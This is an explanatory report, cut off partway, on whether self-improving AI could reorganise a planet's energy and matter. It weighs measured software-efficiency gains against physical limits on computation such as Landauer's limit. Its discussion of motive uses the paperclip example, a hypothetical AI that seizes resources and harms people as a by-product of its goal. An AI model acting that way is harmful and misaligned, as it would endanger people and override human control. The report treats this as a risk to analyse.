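# Could self-improving AI transform a planet's resources, and is intelligence bounded by its substrate?

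## The question, its terms and the quantities involved

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) becomes very fast because AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

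Good (1959) had reached much the same conclusion some years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, all the problems of science and technology would pass to machines, and how the machines handled them would determine whether the result was a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The missed date counts against his forecast more than his reasoning, but his reasoning includes no figures for how much better each machine would be than the last, how long a design would take, or what equipment the work would require.

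Later forecasters have extended the conclusion from machine design to the physical world. In the strongest version, AI that improves AI would become capable enough to reorganise the energy and matter of the Earth, and perhaps of the solar system. This would require better thinking to lead to more factories and power plants. Intelligence would also have to depend less on its substrate, the physical material and machinery on which a computation runs, than most technologies depend on their materials. Good assumed that intelligence could run on a substrate other than the brain. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought that computers would probably come to repeat pulses about a million times faster than the brain does, but he did not infer that the machine would be a million times cleverer. He thought it fairly probable that the machine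 would also have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once.

### Terms

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated cycles. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI system builds a new system instead of editing its own files, or where the gains soon dwindle. One of his minor early examples is an AI system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices, so a faster method can slightly reduce the computation needed to train the next network.

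Recursive self-improvement can therefore be real and slow. The fast case is called an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no minimum speed for it, but defines acceleration as each step in capability taking less time than the step before. Progress would be accelerating if one step took twelve months, the next of equal size took six, and the one after that took three. Ten equal steps of twelve months each would be steady progress, even if the tenth system were very capable.

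Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say when two gains in it are equal. Much of the quantitative work uses effective compute instead, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory doubles its chips and halves the operations its software needs for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that computation has recently grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which they round to a combined tenfold a year.

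Effective compute and intelligence are different quantities. Ord argues that models of rising efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same hardware does more work of a given quality, and that researchers have yet to model an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also put effort into becoming more intelligent. Davidson and colleagues link the two with a rule of thumb from OpenAI's GPT series of language models. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for a jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This rule is based on a handful of past models and may not hold for much larger increases.

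An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. With a doubling every two years, it takes twenty years. Effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, and at that rate it takes under three years.

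### Three questions and six premises

People arguing about an intelligence explosion often don't separate the questions of whether AI can improve itself, how far the improvement can go, and whether it changes the physical world. Evidence on one of these questions may be of little use in answering the others.

AI already contributes to its own improvement in Ord's broad sense, and sceptics can accept this. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed ours by several orders of magnitude.

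Limits determine how far self-improvement can go, but a quantity can accelerate for decades before it reaches one. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. Ord takes the possibility of explosive growth more seriously, but he also expects growth to stop at some point. He says the limit may be many orders of magnitude above the starting level, in which case a model of explosive growth could still be right about most of the increase.

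Even a very large improvement in AI need not change the physical world much. A company could make its software a thousand times more efficient on the chips it already owns without anyone opening a mine or a power station. Davidson and colleagues distinguish feedback through better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Only chip production requires robots that build and run factories. It is also the slowest to respond, since training a leading AI model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. Very fast growth of physical production, once automated factories can build more automated factories, is called an industrial explosion. An intelligence explosion might lead to one, but the two are separate events.

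The whole argument, from better AI to a reorganised planet, has six premises:

1. Intelligence can improve greatly on fixed hardware.
2. The physical ceiling on computation is far above present machines.
3. AI that does AI research accelerates progress, and scarce hardware does not stop it.
4. Capable AI multiplies physical production.
5. The Earth and the solar system hold enough usable energy and matter.
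6. Some AI system, or its owners, would use them this way.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the substrate. Premise 1 is about how much better software could become on existing chips. Premise 2 is about the chips themselves, on which physics sets some firm limits, such as Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. Premise 3 is Good's own step, with the missing rates included. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats it as a problem of reinvestment, in which a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent and the outcome depends on the rate of return. The proviso about hardware matters because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which occupy chips.

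Premises 4 and 5 concern industry and natural resources. Even an excellent solar panel design produces no electricity until someone has mined the materials, built a factory and found a site for the panels.

Premise 6 is about motive, which either machines or people could supply. The argument from machines, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. An exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016) includes the standard illustration, an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. It could threaten people without hating them, because controlling resources would serve its goal and people are made of atoms that could become paperclips. Nor would it need to be conscious; Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point to chess programs, which already pursue a goal without consciousness. Ordinary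 human motives would also be enough. Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of AI chips and algorithms to control an intelligence explosion that runs on software alone, while one that needed factories would also give power to the owners of mines, construction firms and energy supplies. If these owners wanted profit or military strength, premise 6 could hold whatever goals the machines had.

An argument with six premises is more likely to fail than it may sound. If each premise were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the probability that all six hold would be about 26 per cent. But the premises are not independent, because AI that was good enough at research to satisfy premise 3 would probably be useful in designing factories too. The conclusion could also be true, at a later date, even if premise 1 were false. Davidson and colleagues hold that if software improvements proved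 too weak to sustain an explosion, better chips and more chip factories might still sustain one that began more slowly.

### The energy scale

Chips, mines and furnaces all need energy, so power is a convenient common measure for computation and industry. Its unit is the watt, one joule per second.

| | Power (watts) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | about 20 | |
| A very large AI data centre | about 10⁹ | 50 million |
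| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 20,000 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 billion |

The values for the brain and the data centre are round numbers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) gives human energy use in 2021, including fuel as well as electricity, as 19.6 trillion watts. The figure for absorbed sunlight is calculated from the sunlight reaching a surface that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this falls to a quarter, or 340. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of that, leaving 238 watts per square metre. Over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The reflected share and the surface area are the values that *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses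 for its climate estimates.

The world's eight billion or so human brains, whose thinking directs the world economy, run on about 0.16 trillion watts, less than 1 per cent of the energy that humanity uses. The Sun's total output is far greater than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is why some forecasts extend into space. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all of the Sun's energy would allow chip production to grow by about nine orders of magnitude beyond what energy on the Earth could support.

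Astronomers have a coarser scale of the same kind. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how powerful a signal from another civilisation must be for a radio telescope to detect it, and he sorted civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation was close to Earth's technological level at the time and used about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation harnesses the energy of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilisation commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

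Type I has since changed its meaning, as Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, found on going back to the original paper. The astronomer Carl Sagan placed Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and added a tenth of a point for every further factor of ten. In symbols, with P for power in watts,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10.

Humanity scores about 0.73 on Sagan's scale, while Vidal and colleagues, who tie their formula to the Sun's output, put it at 0.67. By Kardashev's own wording, humanity passed Type I decades ago. Its power use would have to grow 500-fold to meet Sagan's definition and nearly 9,000-fold to meet that of the physicist Michio Kaku, who reserves Type I for civilisations that use all the sunlight striking their planet. Because these definitions differ, a figure in watts is clearer than a type or a score.

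The scale also ignores what a civilisation does with its energy. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that a civilisation that wastes energy ranks equal to one that uses the same power for sophisticated computation. This would be a serious fault in a measure of intelligence, but it matters less for measuring how much of a planet's energy a civilisation uses.

### What counts as transforming a planet's resources

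In this report, a transformation of planetary resources means power use of at least 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, because without a number almost any economic growth could qualify. That threshold is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about sixty times what humanity uses now, and 0.91 on Sagan's scale.

Industry of that size would use about one and a half times as much power as all life on Earth, which *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) puts at 0.89 on Sagan's scale, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is also enough power to matter to the climate. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put today's energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre, and the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that humans have added at 2.7. Energy from nuclear or fossil fuel would end up almost entirely as extra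 heat. Solar panels would add less, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

The threshold measures matter only indirectly, through the large amount of energy that mining, refining and assembling material on a planetary scale would take. Reorganising the solar system is a much larger undertaking. The Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a civilisation that wanted more solar power than that would have to collect it in space.

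Ordinary growth could also cross the 1 per cent threshold. Energy use grew by about 2.3 per cent a year in the decade before Nielsen wrote, and at that rate a sixtyfold increase would take 180 years. Vidal and colleagues extend the slower trend since 1975 and project that humanity will reach Type I around 2500; the same trend would cross the threshold in about 260 years. Neither extrapolation is very reliable over such a long period. *Kardashev's Conundrum* tested Kardashev's assumption of steady 1 per cent growth against six decades of energy data and found that the two diverged substantially. Still, the extrapolations show that the claim about AI is largely about how soon the threshold would be crossed. A sixtyfold increase is just under six doublings. If energy use doubled every ten years, it would reach the threshold in about sixty years, and if it doubled every year, in about six.

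## Intelligence compared with technologies tied to their materials

People who say that intelligence is not tied to its hardware may mean one of three things. Some mean that the same thinking can run on different materials, which philosophers call substrate independence. Some mean that thinking needs no particular amount of matter or energy, which is false. Others mean that thinking can improve greatly while the hardware stays the same. Premise 1 depends on this third claim, which substrate independence does not guarantee.

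### Substrate independence

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for substrate independence, known as multiple realisability, in 1967. An octopus and a human have very different nervous systems, but both can apparently be hungry or in pain. Putnam concluded that philosophers should identify a mental state by what causes it and what behaviour it leads to, rather than by the tissue it occurs in.

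Computer science has a more exact version of the idea. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can carry out any procedure that another computing machine can, if it has enough time and memory. That is why a phone can run a game written for a 1980s console.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam's argument describes mental states in broad terms but brains in fine detail. Described just as broadly, the brains of different species have a lot in common, so octopus hunger and human hunger may be poor evidence that one state can occur in very different materials. John Searle argued that a computer running the right program would still understand nothing. His point matters little for industrial forecasts, because a turbine design can be useful whether or not the machine that produced it understands turbines. Language models already write software and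 prove theorems on silicon, so at least those kinds of work do not need neurons.

Software can run on many materials, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that all software relies on hardware for memory, communication and processing. More complex systems have more parts, so he concludes that the supply of matter sets an upper limit on intelligence. Current AI also needs a lot of hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps).

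Substrate independence also doesn't determine how far a method can improve. People can add numbers on an abacus, on paper or on a chip, so addition is about as independent of its substrate as anything could be. But nobody expects to add two long numbers in a thousandth of the steps, because the schoolbook method already uses each digit only once.

### Ceilings on engines, solar cells and steel

Engineers know the ceilings on many physical technologies quite precisely, and present equipment is often close to them.

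| Technology | Ceiling | Good present performance | Greatest remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | 84% of heat turned into work | 64% | 1.3-fold |
| Single-junction solar cell | 33.7% of sunlight turned into electricity | 29% | 1.2-fold |
| Steel made from ore | at least 6.6 billion joules per tonne | a little over 20 billion | 3-fold |

A power station that burns fuel is a heat engine, which produces work as heat flows from a hot place to a cold one. Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that the greatest share of the heat it can turn into work depends only on the two temperatures. In modern notation, with temperatures in kelvin, this share is

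1 − T(cold) / T(hot).

The maximum theoretical efficiency of a turbine with gas at 1,900 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin is 84 per cent. A hotter flame would raise this limit, but the turbine blades can withstand only so much heat.

William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the solar limit in 1961 for a cell made of one semiconductor. Light with too little energy passes through without producing current, and light with more energy than needed loses the surplus as heat. With the best semiconductor, the cell can convert about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers have passed this limit by stacking two semiconductors, and an unlimited stack could reach about 68 per cent, but stacking requires building a different device. Making steel from ore takes at least the energy needed to separate the iron from oxygen.

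These ceilings are firm because the product is energy or metal, which no method can create from nothing. A computation produces an answer, and no conservation law fixes how many steps that must take. For example, engineers often need to split a signal into its frequencies. With a million samples, the direct method takes about 10¹² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about 2 × 10⁷, a 50,000-fold reduction on the same machine.

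Software has limits too. Any method has to read all million samples, so that problem allows at most another 20-fold gain. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers improved 34 per cent of known algorithm families during the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. The share may have fallen because some algorithms were already optimal or because the easy improvements had run out. Intelligence covers many kinds of problems, and nobody has proved a minimum amount of computation for it as a whole. Estimates of how much more improvement is possible on today's chips rely largely on comparisons with the brain.

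### Freezing the chips and the mills

To make the comparison fairer, suppose that nobody could build or replace a chip or a steel mill, and that people could improve only their methods. The world's steel mills run at roughly three-quarters of capacity, so better planning could raise output by about a third. Engineers could also design lighter beams, which is the closest equivalent in steel to better software. But a bridge has to carry its own weight and its traffic, so no design would let the existing mills supply a thousand times as many bridges.

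A thousandfold gain on fixed hardware is not absurd, since the fast Fourier transform gave a larger gain on one problem. Whether AI software would make such a gain has to be measured.

### Measured software progress

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computation it takes, each year, to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

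L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and its data, so each parameter and each word of text counts for more every year.

In a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on one kind of error by combining results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effects of software and computation, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation adds on its own. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement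 to software.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computation needed to match an older model falls. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median slope gives the lower figure in the table below, and an average with subjective weights gives the higher one.

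Two other studies report total gains, which the table converts to annual rates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on one benchmark and found a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency shared across developers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2's error has fallen 700-fold since 2019.

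| Source | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200, as a forecast for the next year |
| Mertens and colleagues | One benchmark, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5-fold | – |
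| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's error, 2019–2026 | about 2.5-fold | – |

Almost all the evidence points to an efficiency gain of several times a year, but the ranges are very wide. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress. Some developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion.

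MIRI's figures are the highest but the least relevant to premise 1. A developer can often match an existing model with little computation by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of its training computation. That comparison leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, and Epoch AI notes that distillation does not allow developers to reach a higher level than before with the same budget. A self-improving system would need to surpass the best existing model.

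Ho and colleagues come closer to an answer for the frozen chips, estimating that with training computation held fixed, software would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so a little over half of recent progress might continue without larger training runs. However, the estimate assumes that a better method saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs, which they did not have the data to test.

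### Gains that appear only at large scale

Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that assumption. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

To find the source of the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computation each model then needed. Their starting point was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and their endpoint was a modern transformer, the type behind today's language models, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. In small training runs, the changes they tested together reduced the computation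 needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

Much of the difference may come from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. This happens when the two networks improve with computation at different rates. Suppose that the removable part of the error falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, where C is computation and b is larger than a. The saving from using the transformer is then proportional to

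C^(b/a − 1).

If b were 1.25 times a, a training run 10,000 times larger would make the saving ten times larger, without anyone inventing anything.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers (352-fold) and a better division of computation between model size and training text (3.7-fold) account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more computation in larger runs. However, Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the dependence on scale might change over that distance.

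Other evidence partly agrees. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that improvements which depend on large-scale computation did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while other improvements helped at every scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of leading models to the amount of computation. In their data, computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, far more than the shared 7.5-fold gain from software.

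The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 suggests the opposite, because GPT-2 is a small and fixed target. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Some improvements shorten training time by keeping chips busier, without reducing the FLOP count. Such gains would be just as useful on frozen chips.

Better data is another possible source of progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of one year's public training methods and one year's public text collection. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the training compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Data gains count towards premise 1 because they need no new chips. But most of these collections were selected from the same archive of web pages,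 and careful selection can improve a fixed archive only so far. Patel and Han think careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

Scale-dependence weakens premise 1 but doesn't refute it. The frozen chips would include today's very large data centres, so a new method that worked well only at large scale could still deliver its full gain there. But the savings from methods already in use would stop growing. Measured annual rates combine that growth with gains from new discoveries, so software on fixed hardware would probably improve more slowly than the rates in the table. There is good evidence for a severalfold gain over a few years, but not for a severalfold gain every year for a decade.

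### Limits that no hardware removes

Some limits apply to any intelligence, however fast its hardware. Computational complexity describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For example, a timetable with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible versions. If the only way to find the best one were to try them all, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

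Practical problems are usually easier than the worst case. A school needs a workable timetable more than the best possible one, and good programs exploit patterns that an exhaustive search ignores. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's comparison of progress in algorithms and hardware across areas that included chess, physics simulation and two families of hard planning and logic problems. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure the areas that are improving quickly. Still, her results show that algorithms can keep improving for decades on problems that are very hard in the worst case.

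Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about twenty days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather is even harder to predict. Because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, he argued, even very fine measurements would not extend detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could not overcome this limit, but planning often doesn't require a detailed forecast. Someone building a solar farm needs to know the average sunshine at the site, not the weather on a particular day next year.

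Other facts are available only from experiments. Two theories may fit all existing data equally well, and thought alone cannot decide between them. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. If one of a million compounds has a certain effect, testing them one at a time takes half a million tests on average. If a laboratory can test mixtures, it can rule out half of the remaining compounds each time and finish in 20 tests. No intelligence could reliably do it in fewer, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities.

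### Objections from the theory of computation

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in 2012 that complexity theory counts against an intelligence explosion. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued in 2010 that AI would lead to much greater intelligence if people produced it by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. McDermott replied that no such method exists if P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

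Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P probably differs from NP, but they reject McDermott's definition of an extendible method. His definition requires each improved program to efficiently solve all problems up to a steadily growing size in one of the hardest classes in NP. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs outperform people by a wide margin. People cannot solve those problems efficiently either, so an AI system could far outperform people without being able to solve them efficiently.

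Their reply is convincing about whether machines can greatly exceed people, but it does not show how quickly they could do so. Each further gain might still be harder to achieve than the one before.

Yampolskiy collects a wider set of obstacles, including a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This argument is valid if "can solve" means "could solve eventually", but the same reasoning would show that a student never learns anything. Forecasts depend on what a system can do within a given time, which rewriting can change enormously.

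He also cites a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about programs that improve themselves without outside input. The nth version contains little information that the original lacked, because it can be specified by the original program and the number n. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for the millionth version. This limit is weaker for AI systems that read new data and run experiments, and even a short program can be very capable.

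Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, such as being intelligent. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that a self-improving system needs to analyse only the particular programs it works on, and can try a different design when it cannot settle a question in reasonable time. Yampolskiy himself accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this limit.

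His more practical concern is testing. A change that makes a system better at chess may make it worse at poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Small errors, harmless at first, could also build up across versions until the system fails or misjudges its successors. Recent experience supports part of this concern. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where it cannot. They also describe an influential finding that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. AI research includes both cases. A computer can check whether a new method trains a model in fewer steps, but Chen and colleagues report that people still choose which research questions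 are worth pursuing.

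## Physical limits on computation

In practice chips keep improving, and premise 2 is that physics leaves a great deal of room to improve them further. Physics limits how little heat a computation can release, how fast it can run and how much information a given space can hold. A machine that resembles a present-day computer would reach the heat limit first.

### The heat of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A box containing a single gas molecule is enough to derive this. Let the molecule's position store the bit, with the left half of the box for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half, whichever side it started on. To do that, the machine removes the partition, so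 that the molecule can roam the whole volume V, and then slowly pushes in a piston from the right until only V/2 remains. A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work done by the piston is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The box stays at the same temperature, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, and all the work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

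The result does not depend on the gas, because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state (Seth Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000). The information in an erased bit therefore has to move either to another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

A colder computer would release less heat per bit, but on Earth a refrigerator would have to pump that heat out into warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to bring the total back up to that of a room-temperature computer. Running colder saves energy only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

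Today's best AI chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so each operation releases about 35 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum heat from erasing one bit. Part of this gap comes from the energy needed to make chips reliable. Heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, which can flip a bit by accident. An energy barrier of height E reduces the chance of this to roughly e^(−E/kT) each time a transistor switches. An AI chip makes around 10¹⁹ switches a second, so it would make about a million errors a second with a barrier of 30 kT, and about one every four months with 60 kT. The higher barrier is nearly 90 times Landauer's limit.

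### Computing without erasing

Only logical operations that lose information must release kT ln 2 of heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly speculated that every logical operation must. An AND operation loses information because it outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so someone who sees only a 0 cannot tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information.

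Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations alone can carry out any computation. Lloyd describes a suitable operation, the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. The gate is reversible because applying it a second time restores the original three bits.

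The saved inputs accumulate as the computation goes on, and erasing them would release the heat that saving them avoided. Bennett's solution was to copy the final answer and then run the computation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes a lot of extra memory.

Reversible computing also has to be slow. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V, through a resistance R and over a time t, wastes about

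(RC/t) × CV².

A reversible computer that takes ten times as long over each step wastes a tenth as much energy, but it needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Its signals must also be synchronized, which would mean redesigning the circuits from scratch. Error correction sets a limit too, because the machine must eventually erase its record of each error, and erasing it dissipates energy. No commercial AI chip works reversibly. If engineers could build one cheaply enough, it could go below Landauer's limit, and the cost of hardware would replace the cost of energy as the main constraint.

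### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

t = h / 4E

to move to a state that is fully distinguishable from the first, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. It can therefore take at most 4E/h steps a second. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted all the energy in its mass, mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and found a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more parts makes no difference, because each part gets less energy and slows down in proportion.

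Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure in the 1960s: c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem provides a more rigorous basis for a limit of the same kind.

The limit on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

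I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this gives about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole would reach Bekenstein's bound, and Lloyd's own figure for the ultimate laptop is about 10³¹.

Nobody could use such a machine. Its contents would be at about a billion degrees and would hold as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases. Each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the case, so the parts would have to work almost independently. The machine would also have to compute reversibly, without erasing information, because if each operation erased one bit, it would give off 4,000 times as much power as the Sun, even at room temperature.

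*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) uses a conjectured limit on the accuracy of any clock to lower Lloyd's figure by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine for serial work. It also considers a more realistic machine that stores one quantum bit in each atomic nucleus, for which the Margolus–Levitin limit is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A current AI system performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram of equipment, so the quantum limits are too high to affect any forecast of AI.

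### Heat removal, memory traffic and signal delay

Computers reach practical limits far sooner. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If a solid block of processors doubled in width, height and depth, it would produce eight times the heat but have only four times the surface to lose it through. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, gives off about 700 watts from roughly eight square centimetres of silicon. That is why AI chips are flat, and why manufacturers stack memory many layers deep but have much more trouble stacking processors.

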